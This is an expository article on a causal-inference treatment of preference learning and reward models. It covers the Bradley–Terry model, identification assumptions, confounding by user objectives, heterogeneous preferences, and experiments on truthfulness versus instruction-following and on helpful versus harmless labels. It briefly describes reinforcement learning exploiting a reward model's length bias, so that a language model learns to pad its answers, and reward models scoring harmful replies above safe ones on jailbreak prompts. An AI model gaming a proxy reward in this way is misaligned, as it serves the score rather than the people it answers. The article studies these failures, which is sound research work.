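# Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's causal perspective on preference learning for AI alignment

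## Reward models and the paper's causal question

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, by the University of Cambridge machine-learning researchers Katarzyna Kobalczyk and Mihaela van der Schaar, examines the usual way of teaching a language model what people want. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person chooses, and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat this as a problem of causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would have happened under conditions nobody observed. They set out assumptions under which recorded choices reveal what people would choose among other texts, argue that common ways of collecting data violate these assumptions, and illustrate the failures with two experiments. They posted the paper on 6 June 2025, and it appeared that July in the proceedings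 of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

### From choices to a score

Developers ask for comparisons because people find them easier than grading, and because one person's six out of ten is another's eight. Each record in a preference dataset has four parts: a prompt X, two responses Y and Y', and a label L, which is 1 if the person chose Y and 0 if the person chose Y'.

People do not all choose alike. When researchers at OpenAI collected comparisons of summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), their labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time. A model of such data therefore has to predict probabilities, and the common choice is the Bradley–Terry–Luce (BTL) model, which goes back to a statistics paper of 1952. It assumes that every response to a prompt has a hidden numerical reward r(X, Y), and that

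P(Y preferred to Y') = σ(r(X, Y) − r(X, Y')).

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give even odds. A difference of 1 gives σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that people prefer the higher-scored response 73% of the time; a difference of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so rewards of 5 and 4 give the same result as 105 and 104.

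To fit the reward function, developers look for the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. They do this by minimizing the negative log-likelihood, which is the average over all records of

−log σ(r(X, chosen response) − r(X, rejected response)).

For a pair whose scores differ by 1, this loss is 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scored response and 1.31 if the person chose the other, so training changes the scores more after a surprising choice than after an expected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It differs from the regression in a statistics course in the size of the function r. Developers take a language model already trained on large amounts of text and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. According to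 *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the resulting models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters. *RRC* (2026) describes a second design that is now mainstream, the generative reward model, which writes its judgment in words. But *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) still presents the BTL formula as the common way to model preferences, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also build on it.

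The formula doesn't distinguish labelers who make mistakes from labelers who want different things, and the 72% agreement among labelers is consistent with either. If each labeler picks the better summary with probability 0.83 and otherwise slips, two of them will agree 72% of the time. Two labelers drawn at random will also agree 72% of the time if nobody ever slips but 83% of labelers firmly want one kind of summary and 17% firmly want the other. A reward difference of 1.6 fits both cases equally well, though in the second case a fixed minority gets the wrong summary every time.

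Once trained, the reward model stands in for the human raters. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) write the standard objective as the average reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model has drifted from its starting point. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a proxy. Liu and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which the longer response wins 80% of the time. A reward model could reach 80% accuracy on it just by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and reinforcement learning would then train the language model to pad its answers.

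Reinforcement learning also changes which texts the reward model has to score. It moves the language model toward responses that nobody compared, often to prompts that are not in the dataset. High accuracy on further comparisons like those in the dataset is weak evidence that the reward model will score these new responses correctly.

### A drug trial with very many arms

In a drug trial with two arms, each patient takes either a drug or a placebo, and doctors record who recovers within a month. Each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one with the placebo, and the drug's effect on her is the difference between them. Nobody can observe this difference, because she takes only one of the two. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. The statistical solution he described is to estimate the average effect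 across patients instead. The recovery rate among those who took the drug is used to estimate what the rate would have been if everyone had taken it, and likewise for the placebo. This works if the two groups are alike at the start, and assigning patients by coin toss makes them alike apart from chance differences.

An average effect of zero can hide large effects on individuals. In their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins imagine a family of 20 in which ten would die with a heart transplant and ten would die without one. The average effect is zero, but the transplant would kill six members who would otherwise have lived and save six who would otherwise have died. Similarly, if half of users prefer one response and half prefer the other, the BTL model gives the two responses equal rewards, even though no user is indifferent.

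Kobalczyk and van der Schaar define the treatment as the whole tuple (X, Y, Y'), a prompt together with both responses, and the outcome as the label L. Both responses belong to the same arm of the trial, and a different prompt or pair of responses makes a different arm. A person sees both responses, and the researcher then measures which one they choose, as a doctor measures recovery. The potential outcome L(x; y, y') is the choice a person would make if shown prompt x with responses y and y', whether or not anyone ever shows them to that person. The trial therefore has as many arms as there are combinations of texts, and each participant sees a handful of them.

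With this notation one can separate two quantities that ordinary reward modeling runs together. The training loss fits

P(L = 1 | X = x, Y = y, Y' = y'),

the share choosing y among people who did in fact see these texts. A developer who wants to serve everybody needs

P(L(x; y, y') = 1),

the share who would choose y if the whole population saw them. The first describes a record. The second answers a "what if" question, and for texts outside the dataset there is no record to consult at all, so the answer has to come from assumptions about how choices on some texts carry over to others.

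The labels help little with this. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a BTL label records which response won but not which of its qualities decided the choice. Someone who picked a long, accurate answer over a short, sloppy one may have cared about the accuracy, the length or both. Whether that person would also have picked a short, accurate answer is again a question about a potential outcome.

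### Three assumptions

Causal inference has standard conditions for deriving the second quantity from the first, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar restate them for preference data.

The mildest assumption is consistency, L = L(X; Y, Y'), which means that the recorded choice is the one the labeler would make if shown those texts. This can fail, though it looks like a tautology, because a treatment may not be one definite thing. Hernán and Robins give the example of a transplant whose result depends on the surgeon. With preferences, the same response might appear with clean headings on one screen and cluttered with asterisks on another, and a labeler might choose the first and reject the second. L(x; y, y') then has no single value. The same problem arises if a labeler's verdict depends on what came earlier in the session, such as a run of terrible answers that makes a mediocre one look good.

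Unconfoundedness carries more of the weight. In symbols, L(x; y, y') ⊥ (X, Y, Y') for all x, y and y', where ⊥ means "is independent of". Knowing which texts a person saw gives no information about how that person would judge any given texts. A platform that hands out prompts and responses at random meets this condition by design. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, accordingly treat crowdsourced ratings, where annotators read what the platform assigns them, as randomized experiments. (The guarantee covers the population of annotators, who may differ from the eventual users.)

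The condition is much harder to believe when people judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Suppose that experienced programmers ask about memory leaks and prefer bare code, while beginners ask about loops and prefer explanations. A reward model fitted to their recorded choices will favor bare code for memory leaks, even when a beginner asks about one and cannot understand the code. Experience is a confounder, a common cause that affects both which prompts people write and which answers they prefer. If the platform had recorded each user's experience, analysts could compare users with similar experience, and independence would only need to hold within each group. They still could never confirm that it does because, as Hernán and Robins explain, the check would require people's outcomes under a treatment they did not receive.

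Positivity requires that P(X = x, Y = y, Y' = y') > 0 for every combination the developer wants a prediction on. A trial that gives everyone the drug provides no data on the placebo. Likewise, if every truthful response in a dataset is also long, the dataset has no direct evidence of how people would judge a short truthful one. Researchers can look for such gaps, but not for confounding.

Positivity is a strange condition to apply to exact texts. A language model that samples its words at random gives almost any string some tiny probability, so responses can satisfy the condition in theory even if any particular one appears once or never. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. Lin and colleagues need a similar condition and think it unlikely to cause trouble in practice, partly because developers often tune a model on the relevant kind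 of text first. That seems too optimistic, because their basic method weights each rating by the probability that the new language model produces the text divided by the probability that the platform assigned it, and a few texts with enormous weights can dominate the average. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead restate positivity for the properties of a text, such as truthfulness or conciseness, rather than its exact wording.

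When all three assumptions hold, the share of people shown the texts who chose y equals the share of the whole population who would choose y if shown them. The paper's identification theorems start from this equality.

### Earlier causal work and the claim to novelty

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar credit several predecessors, who used causal tools in different ways. Lin and colleagues worked with numerical ratings of single texts, such as upvotes, instead of paired responses. They defined potential outcomes for a reader's rating, and combined the weighting just described with a model that predicts ratings, so that the estimate stays unbiased if either component is right. Xia and colleagues, in *Aligning as Debiasing* (2024), looked for the sources of offensive and stereotyped output, and treated a language model's pretraining data and its prompts as confounders. Reber, Richardson and colleagues,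 in *RATE* (2024), studied how much an attribute such as positive sentiment raises the score from a finished reward model. In their method, a language model rewrites a response to flip the attribute, then rewrites the result to flip it back, and the two rewrites are compared. Comparing a rewrite with the original would mislead because the rewriting model also fixes typos, which affects both rewrites but not the original. Liu and colleagues drew a causal graph that separates how well a response fits its prompt from artifacts such as length and bold type. They then added training pairs that marked a response to the prompt as better than a response taken from another prompt. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar do not cite *Beyond Reward Hacking* (January 2025), which also used causal inference against length bias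 and sycophancy in reward models.

This work mostly concerns the texts and the models. Reber and colleagues, for instance, can run a reward model on any response, so their difficulty is producing a response that differs in only one respect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar study the choices of people, who cannot be rerun as a model can. They claim novelty for studying confounding by user-specific objectives, where a user's goal affects both the prompt and how the user judges the answers.

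The claim should be narrowed somewhat, because Lin and colleagues had already described the same structure for readers. In their example, people who use hate speech are more likely both to engage with hateful texts and to rate them well, so a language model tuned on these ratings learns to overestimate how much readers in general like such texts. The 2025 paper extends the idea to people who write a prompt and choose between two responses, and to the reward model that generalizes their choices to everyone else. The extension matters in practice because Lin and colleagues' remedy, random assignment, has a drawback in this setting. Users who are randomly assigned a prompt have to judge answers to someone else's question.

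## Theory: what pairwise comparisons can and cannot identify

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the observable data, together with the stated assumptions, leaves only one possible value for it. If two values would produce the same distribution of data, collecting more data cannot show which is correct. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove that the share of people who would choose a given response is identifiable, first for exact texts and then for texts described by their features. Their result about rewards requires the further assumption that all users share one reward function, and much of the later theory is about what happens without it.

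### From recorded choices to reward differences

Proposition 1 covers exact texts. Under consistency, unconfoundedness and positivity,

E[L(x; y, y')] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y' = y'].

Since L is 0 or 1, both sides are shares: the whole population's on the left, the recorded one on the right.

The proof takes two steps. Under unconfoundedness, the people who saw these texts would judge them no differently, on average, from everybody else, so

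E[L(x; y, y')] = E[L(x; y, y') | X = x, Y = y, Y' = y'].

Positivity ensures that the group on the right exists. Everyone in that group saw x, y and y', so by consistency their potential choice L(x; y, y') is the recorded choice L. Replacing one with the other gives the proposition.

Corollary 1 goes from shares to rewards. In the BTL model the share who choose y is the sigmoid of a reward difference, and the sigmoid has an inverse. If p is the recorded share, then

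R(x, y) − R(x, y') = log(p / (1 − p)).

The rewards are not identifiable, because adding any amount b(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves the differences between them unchanged. A reward model could score every answer about cooking 100 points above every answer about law and fit the data equally well. This does little harm in reinforcement learning, because the best language model for each prompt depends only on how the responses to that prompt compare. But a developer can't use the scores to tell which prompts the language model handles badly.

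### From exact texts to their features

The result is of little practical use for exact texts. Most combinations of a prompt and two responses in a dataset have a single label, so the recorded share preferring one response is 0% or 100%, and the formula gives an infinite reward difference. Texts outside the dataset have no recorded share, and there are far too many possible texts to fix this by collecting more labels.

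Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume latent sufficiency, meaning that a limited set of features determines the reward. The features of the prompt, Z^X, might include its topic or the type of task. The features of the response, Z^T, might include its correctness, tone and length. Two prompt-response pairs with the same features have the same reward, whatever their wording. The prompt's features usually change how the response's features affect the reward. If they only added a constant, they would cancel out when comparing two responses to the same prompt. In the paper's example, the ideal summary is more concise than the ideal piece of creative writing, so people might prefer the more concise of two responses for a summary but not for creative writing.

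The matching assumption is latent positivity, which requires that every combination of Z^X, Z^T and Z'^T (the features of the second response) has some probability of turning up. With these two assumptions, consistency and unconfoundedness, Proposition 2 is

E[L(x; y, y')] = E[L | Z^X = z^X, Z^T = z^T, Z'^T = z'^T],

where the lower-case letters stand for the features of x, y and y'. The proof repeats the two steps above with features in place of texts. This works because a choice in the BTL model depends only on the reward difference and on noise unrelated to the texts, and under latent sufficiency the reward difference depends only on the features. To predict choices between two new responses, one can average the labels of old records that have the same features.

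It is hard to meet both assumptions at once. Counting the entire text as a feature satisfies latent sufficiency but leaves latent positivity as hopeless as before. A short list of features makes positivity plausible but may omit something people care about. Even a modest list requires a lot of data. Five yes-or-no features for the prompt and ten for each response give 2^25, or about 34 million, combinations. For comparison, the January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models, had 240,000 votes (Aiyer and Shao, 2026, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*). Some combinations are also rare by nature, such as an answer that is both complete and succinct.

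Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call their assumptions sufficient but not strictly necessary, and suggest that weaker ones may be enough when data come from several environments. The BTL model already removes the need to compare every pair of responses directly. If the data include comparisons of response a with b and of b with c, adding the two reward differences gives the difference between a and c. Chains of comparisons must still reach every relevant combination of features.

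*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines connectivity, a measure of how well a dataset can distinguish between candidate reward functions. It is based on how much functions that rank the texts of interest differently also differ on the pairs in the dataset. If some such functions agree on every pair, connectivity is zero and the data cannot distinguish between them. Connectivity is similar to positivity but is a matter of degree, and developers can compute it without listing the latent features. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset. Two datasets that emphasize safety had connectivities of 3.3 and 0.9 (in units of 0.0001) and accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%. A third dataset, SHP, had a connectivity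 of 15.1 and an accuracy of 78.4%. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82.2% with a connectivity of only 9.0, which the researchers attribute to larger differences between the rewards. Four datasets in which accuracy only loosely follows connectivity are weak evidence, but they suggest that very low connectivity is a warning sign.

### Confounding: who wrote the prompt

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar illustrate confounding with medical experts and untrained users. Experts ask more about niche topics, which brings them answers full of jargon, and they also like such answers more. The paper gives no numbers, so suppose that experts write 90% of the jargon-heavy prompts, and that they prefer a detailed answer to a plain one 80% of the time, laypeople only 30%. On these prompts the detailed answer wins

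0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%

of the recorded comparisons. If the platform instead assigned the prompts at random to a population of half experts and half laypeople, it would win 55%. The reward difference would fall from 1.10 to 0.20. With only 30% experts in the population, the detailed answer would win 45%, and the plain answer would get the higher reward.

If the platform records who is an expert, analysts can recover the 80% and the 30% separately and weight them to match any population. This requires overlap. If no layperson ever wrote a jargon-heavy prompt, analysts could not estimate the 30% from the data.

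Whether 75% is a mistake depends on what the developer wants to predict. If the same people keep sending the same prompts after deployment, experts will receive nine in ten of the answers to jargon-heavy prompts, and 75% of recipients will prefer the detailed answer. The figure from random assignment gives a lot of weight to laypeople's opinions of answers to questions they rarely ask. In the population with 30% experts, a developer who adjusted for expertise would switch to the plain answer, which only 25% of the people asking would prefer. The causal figure is useful when the mix of users changes, for example if a hospital gives the model to patients who paste in their lab reports. A system that adapts its answers to each user needs the separate figures of 80% and 30%.

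A language model usually has no information about a prompt's author beyond the prompt itself, so among people who write the same prompt, only chance determines who gets which responses. The records for any single prompt therefore amount to a randomized experiment on those people. However, confounding arises when a reward model pools different prompts, as it must, because few prompts occur twice. Suppose it treats all medical questions alike. Experts' questions get most of the jargon-filled answers, and experts judge those answers, so the model learns that jargon improves medical answers in general. Reinforcement learning can then add jargon to the answers laypeople get, even if the mix of users never changes.

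### Heterogeneity: one reward for people who disagree

Random assignment of prompts would remove the confounding, but experts and laypeople would still want different answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat this heterogeneity as a separate problem. Proposition 1 still holds, since 55% is the correct share for the evenly split population. But Corollary 1 fails because it sets that share equal to the sigmoid of a single reward difference. When the difference varies from person to person, the share is the average of many sigmoids, which is not the sigmoid of the average difference.

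Suppose that the first response's reward minus the second's is −1 for 70% of users and +5 for the other 30%. The average difference is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 5 = +0.8, which favors the first response. The majority chooses it 26.9% of the time and the minority 99.3%, so overall it wins only 48.6% of comparisons. A BTL model fitted to these choices estimates a difference of −0.055, which favors the second response. Raising the minority's difference from +5 to +50 would increase the first response's win rate only to 48.8%, because the minority already chooses it almost every time.

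A population in which every user has a difference of −0.055 would also choose the first response 48.6% of the time. If each person gives one anonymous label, the two populations produce identical data, though their average rewards have opposite signs. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. With at least two responses and two types of user, no algorithm using a bounded number of anonymous comparisons is guaranteed to beat chance by any fixed margin at ranking responses by average reward.

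Shirali and colleagues argue that the average reward is the natural target for a single model that serves everyone. Each type's rewards are identifiable only up to a constant, and weighted sums are the only ways of combining them that give the same ranking whatever those constants are. Weighting each person equally then gives the average. But a reward difference in the BTL model measures how consistently someone chooses, not necessarily how much the choice matters to them. For example, someone who always picks British spelling has a larger reward difference than someone who wavers between two pieces of medical advice.

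Ordinary reward modeling can rank responses differently from their average reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a BTL model fitted to unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of winning against the alternatives. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly improves the answers for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the grant. The Borda ranking agrees with the average reward if people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every response and are independent between responses. This condition fails in the Pell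 Grant example because the poorer students differ from the rest on one particular subject.

A response's Borda count also depends on which alternatives it is compared with. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three responses and two equally common types of user. One type's rewards for the responses are 6, 1 and 4, and the other's are 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward regardless of which alternatives are sampled. But if the third response makes up 4% of the sampled alternatives instead of 2%, the Borda winner changes from the second response to the first. They also estimated rewards for political groups from Pew Research Center surveys, and found that changing the mix of sampled options could change the Borda ranking on 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top choice on 136.

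Pukdee and colleagues explain this dependence more generally by showing that the BTL training loss is a constant plus the average KL divergence between the recorded choice shares and the predicted ones, with more weight on pairs that occur more often in the data. When no reward function fits all the shares, training finds the closest approximation, which depends on the pairs the platform collected. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the true preferences did not fit a BTL model, and by 2.8 points when they did. Because training approximates the recorded shares, it does not correct for confounding, and in the expert example even a perfect fit would return 75%.

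### Repeated questions and a third option

Anonymous choices look the same whether people waver or split into firm, opposed camps. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a third possibility, that people have no preference and pick a response because the form requires one. Asking the same person the same question twice separates firm camps from wavering. In the 70/30 population above, two different people disagree 50% of the time, but one person contradicts herself only 28% of the time. If everyone instead had a reward difference of −0.055, both figures would be 50%. An option to abstain reveals how many people have no preference. Telling all three cases apart requires both the repeated question and the option to abstain. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data built from their proofs, and they assume that a person's second answer is independent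 of the first. People who remember their first answer and repeat it would seem firmer than they are.

Two answers per person are still too few to identify the average reward. Aiyer and Shao use the series

log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ [p^k − (1 − p)^k] / k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …,

where p is the probability that a particular person chooses the first response. With d answers from each person to the same question, analysts can estimate the population average of the first d terms. For the 70/30 population the sum stays negative up to the fourth term and turns positive at the fifth, so five answers per person would reveal that the average favors the first response. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of answers needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average reward that the ranking must resolve, and that no method can improve on this rate. That sounds cheap,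 but the 240,000 votes in the LM Arena dataset came from 90,000 users, fewer than three votes each across all questions.

Another remedy is to keep collecting one answer per person but ask a different question. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that each user's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and try to recover how the weights vary across users. This is impossible if each user makes only one choice between two responses. If half of users have weights β and the other half have −β, every pair splits 50–50, whatever β is. The data would be the same whether users were split between long and short answers or between formal and casual ones.

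The proof relies on an exact balance. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) cites a result that a mixture of two BTL populations is identifiable except in rare cases, provided there are at least five items and people compare every pair. The balanced population is one of those rare cases. But preference datasets seldom have five responses to a prompt compared in all pairs, and developers don't know in advance that there are exactly two types of user.

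Asking users for the best of three responses can distinguish divided users from indifferent ones, which pairwise comparisons cannot do. Suppose that half of users assign rewards of 3, 0 and −3 to the long, medium and short responses, and the other half assign the reverse. The long and short responses will each win about 48% of the time and the medium one 5%, whereas indifferent users would choose each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem from econometrics. Besides the three options, it requires that extreme weights are not too common, that the features of the responses vary enough in every direction, and that users' weights are independent of the features of the texts they see. Similarly, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that in a model with normally distributed rewards, choices among three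 options can reveal how the rewards of different responses are correlated, but choices between two cannot.

In practice, the gain from adding a third option was modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each user made one choice. Their algorithm alternates between estimating each user's type and training a separate language model for each type. Its accuracy for the two opposed personalities was 51.5% and 55.0% with two options, and 58.4% for both with three. Training on the true types gave 76.0% and 77.3%.

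The algorithm also assumes that every type of user is equally likely to see any given prompt. Chidambaram and colleagues justify this by saying that platforms assign prompts to annotators at random, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar doubt this when users write their own prompts. In the expert example, best-of-three choices on jargon-heavy prompts would come from a group that is 90% expert. Choices on other prompts would come from a different mix, but the theorem assumes a single population. Repeated questions are similarly limited, because they can show how much the people who write a prompt disagree but provide no information about people who would never have written it.

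## Controlled experiments: correlated features and user objectives

A dataset can contain every kind of comparison that the identification theorems require but very few of the informative ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran two experiments on this problem. In the first, two good qualities of a response tend to occur together. In the second, users' objectives are correlated with the type of prompt they write. Both use simulated preferences, so the researchers could control the strength of the correlation.

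### Truthfulness and instruction-following

The responses in UltraFeedback come with separate ratings for several qualities, including truthfulness and how well the response follows instructions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined the reward as

r = 1/4 × truthfulness + 3/4 × instruction-following

and computed the preference labels from it, so they knew what a reward model ought to learn. They built training sets of 15,000 pairs that differed in the correlation ρ between the two qualities, and trained a small neural network on each set. The networks did not process the texts directly. Their inputs were embeddings, lists of numbers that the language model Llama-3-8B computes to represent a text, and Llama itself stayed fixed throughout.

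Each network was then tested on ordinary pairs and on a shifted test, which used only pairs in which one response is more truthful and the other follows the instructions better. The correlation between the two qualities in the shifted test was −0.8.

| Correlation in training | Training pairs on which the qualities disagree | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, shifted test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
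| 0 | 50% (7,500) | 69.3% | 64.5% | 4.8 points |
| 0.9 | 14% (about 2,150) | 67.6% | 57.8% | 9.8 points |

The second column explains most of what happens. If one response is better on both qualities, any positive weights favor it, whether they are 1/4 and 3/4 or the other way round. A network learns the relative weights mainly from pairs on which the qualities disagree, and correlation makes these scarce. Their share is

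1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π,

provided that the differences between the two responses follow a normal distribution, which whole-number ratings only approximate. To see where the formula comes from, picture the two differences as the shadows of one randomly pointing arrow on two axes, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the axes. The shadows have opposite signs in a fraction of cases equal to that angle divided by 180°. With ρ = 0 the angle is 90° and the fraction is a half. With ρ = 0.9 it is 26°, which gives 14%.

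Correlation also makes truthfulness a much better predictor of the label than its weight in the reward would suggest. Under the same normal approximation, and with equally variable ratings, a rule based only on truthfulness would pick the higher-reward response in 60% of pairs at ρ = 0 and 89% at ρ = 0.9. A network that gave truthfulness too much weight would therefore do almost as well on most training pairs but much worse on the shifted test. This is causal misidentification, in which the learned reward relies on a feature that is merely correlated with the one that matters more. The results fit this account, since raising the correlation to 0.9 lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on the ordinary test and 6.7 on the shifted one. However, the weights a network has learned can't be determined from accuracy alone, and a network that had only learned instruction-following less well would also do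 worse on the shifted test.

Correlation accounts for 5.0 points of the 9.8-point gap. The other 4.8 points appear even without correlation, because the shifted test is harder for any network. When two qualities disagree, their contributions to the reward partly cancel, so the responses have similar rewards and a small error is enough to reverse their order.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this a statistical problem, not a failure of identification. At a correlation of 0.9, every combination of the two qualities can still occur, so latent positivity holds and enough data would reveal the correct weights. But the amount of data needed grows quickly with the correlation. At 0.9, a dataset would need about 52,000 pairs to include as many disagreements between the two qualities as 15,000 uncorrelated pairs do.

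The size of the effect probably depends on the set-up. Even with uncorrelated data, the networks got three in ten ordinary pairs wrong. A reward model that also adjusts the underlying language model might separate the two qualities with fewer examples. But the shortage of informative pairs comes from the data, so any reward model trained on the same data would have the same shortage.

### Helpful and harmless objectives

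The second experiment uses HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Each record contains a conversation with an AI assistant and two candidates for the assistant's final reply. Raters chose the more helpful and honest reply in one half of the data and the less harmful reply in the other. The prompts in the helpful half are mostly ordinary questions and requests, while those in the harmless half are mostly attempts to provoke bad behavior. The dataset therefore doesn't show, for example, which answer to a request for burglary tips raters would consider more helpful.

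Siththaranjan and colleagues filled this gap with a language model. They had found that reward models trained on the combined data scored replies to provocations by harmlessness and all other replies by helpfulness. To prevent this, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite objective, using instructions based on those Anthropic gave its human raters. For harmlessness, they had it pick the more harmful reply and then reversed its answer. As a check, they also had it label replies by the original objective. It agreed with the human labels 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with the raters.

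Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used this augmented data to simulate users, each with a recorded objective C, either helpfulness or harmlessness. An example is matched if the prompt comes from the half of the dataset that belongs to the user's objective, and mismatched otherwise (the paper calls these "consistent" and "inconsistent"). The symbol ρ now stands for the share of matched examples instead of a correlation. At ρ = 0.5, a user's objective is independent of the type of prompt. At ρ = 0.9, only 3,000 of the 30,000 training examples are mismatched. At ρ = 1.0, none are, so no user in the data judges a provocation by helpfulness or an ordinary question by harmlessness, and overlap fails. The validation data, which developers use to monitor training, had the same ρ as the training data, so at ρ = 1.0 it could not reveal a problem with mismatched examples.

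### Three reward models

All three models receive the user's objective. The Base model uses a single network for both objectives. The Multihead model has a shared network that turns a prompt and response into a representation, a list of numbers that summarizes them. It then has a separate output layer, or head, for each objective. Every example trains the shared network, but only examples from users whose objective is helpfulness train the helpfulness head. This is a weakness at ρ = 1.0, where the helpfulness head is never trained on answers to provocations.

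The Adversarial model addresses this by trying to make the two groups of users look alike. It adds a classifier that tries to guess C from the representation, and trains the shared network to minimize

preference loss − λ × classifier loss,

with λ = 1.0. The preference loss is the usual BTL loss, computed with the head for the user's own objective, and it rewards the shared network for keeping whatever predicts people's choices. The classifier loss is high when the classifier guesses C badly. The classifier itself adjusts its weights to lower that loss. Because of the minus sign, the shared network does the opposite, removing information that would help the classifier. The coefficient λ sets how much predictive accuracy the network will give up to hide C.

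Gradient reversal, a technique from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), lets the shared network and the classifier train against each other in the same run. Training adjusts a network by passing gradients backward through it, which indicate how each weight affects the loss. A reversal layer between the shared network and the classifier passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the gradients coming back by −1, so updates to the shared network that would have helped the classifier hinder it instead.

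The goal is a representation that doesn't encode whether a prompt is a provocation. Each head should then apply what it has learned from one type of prompt to the other. Ordinary preference data has no label for prompt type, so C serves as a proxy. In this simulation, the texts are related to C only through the type of prompt, so ρ limits how accurately a classifier can predict C from them.

This makes the pressure on the shared network depend strongly on ρ. Suppose the two objectives are equally common and the classifier uses the standard cross-entropy loss. A classifier with no information has a loss of 0.69. At ρ = 0.5, the best classifier that knows the prompt type also has a loss of 0.69, so the shared network gains nothing by concealing the type. At ρ = 0.9, that classifier's loss is 0.33, and the shared network can gain 0.37 by concealing the type. At ρ = 1.0, the possible gain is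 0.69, which is as much as the model could reduce its preference loss by going from guessing to perfect prediction.

### Results on mismatched examples

The Adversarial model did better than Base on mismatched examples at ρ = 0.9 and worse at ρ = 1.0.

| Accuracy on mismatched examples | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 55.9% | 54.9% |
| Adversarial | 58.9% | 53.5% |

At ρ = 1.0, the Multihead model scored 53.8%, between the other two. All three scores are within 1.4 points of each other and not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so their order deserves little weight. It is more informative that the adversarial training didn't help.

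Replacing 10% of the matched examples with mismatched ones (going from ρ = 1.0 to 0.9) improved the Adversarial model by 5.4 points but Base by only 1.0. At ρ = 0.9, Adversarial scored 3.0 points higher than Base, but without mismatched examples the adversarial term did not help. The gain therefore depended on combining the adversarial term with a few thousand mismatched examples.

An example by Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, shows why the adversarial term cannot be relied on at ρ = 1.0. They label points in a square by whether they lie in the upper half. All the training points are in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and all the test points are in the other two. In training, being in the upper half is the same as being in the left half, so a rule based on horizontal position fits the data as well as one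 based on vertical position. On the test points, the horizontal rule is always wrong, while the vertical rule is still always right. Matching the representation's distribution across training and testing doesn't help choose between the rules, because each coordinate on its own already has the same distribution in both.

At ρ = 1.0, the user's objective and the prompt type are perfectly correlated in the training data. Judging by either one gives the same predictions on every training example but can give opposite predictions on examples where the two are mismatched. A model may happen to learn the right rule because of its architecture, but nothing in the data favors that rule unless the training set includes at least a few mismatched examples.

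### Recorded objectives and synthetic labels

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that they gave the models each user's objective. The remaining difficulty is that some groups rarely write some prompts, so the experiment tests poor overlap rather than hidden confounding, where a platform has no record of why users judge as they do. The paper's warning about user-written prompts mostly concerns hidden confounding.

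Siththaranjan and colleagues did withhold the objective from their reward models. They measured how often a model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A model trained only on helpfulness labels did so for 52.4% of these prompts, and one trained only on harmlessness labels for 3.7%. For a model trained on both sets of labels, with no indication of which was which, the rate was 25.1%. However, the random relabeling had made the objective independent of the prompt, so this is evidence about heterogeneity, not confounding. To test hidden confounding, researchers could train a model on the augmented data at ρ = 0.9 without giving it the objective.

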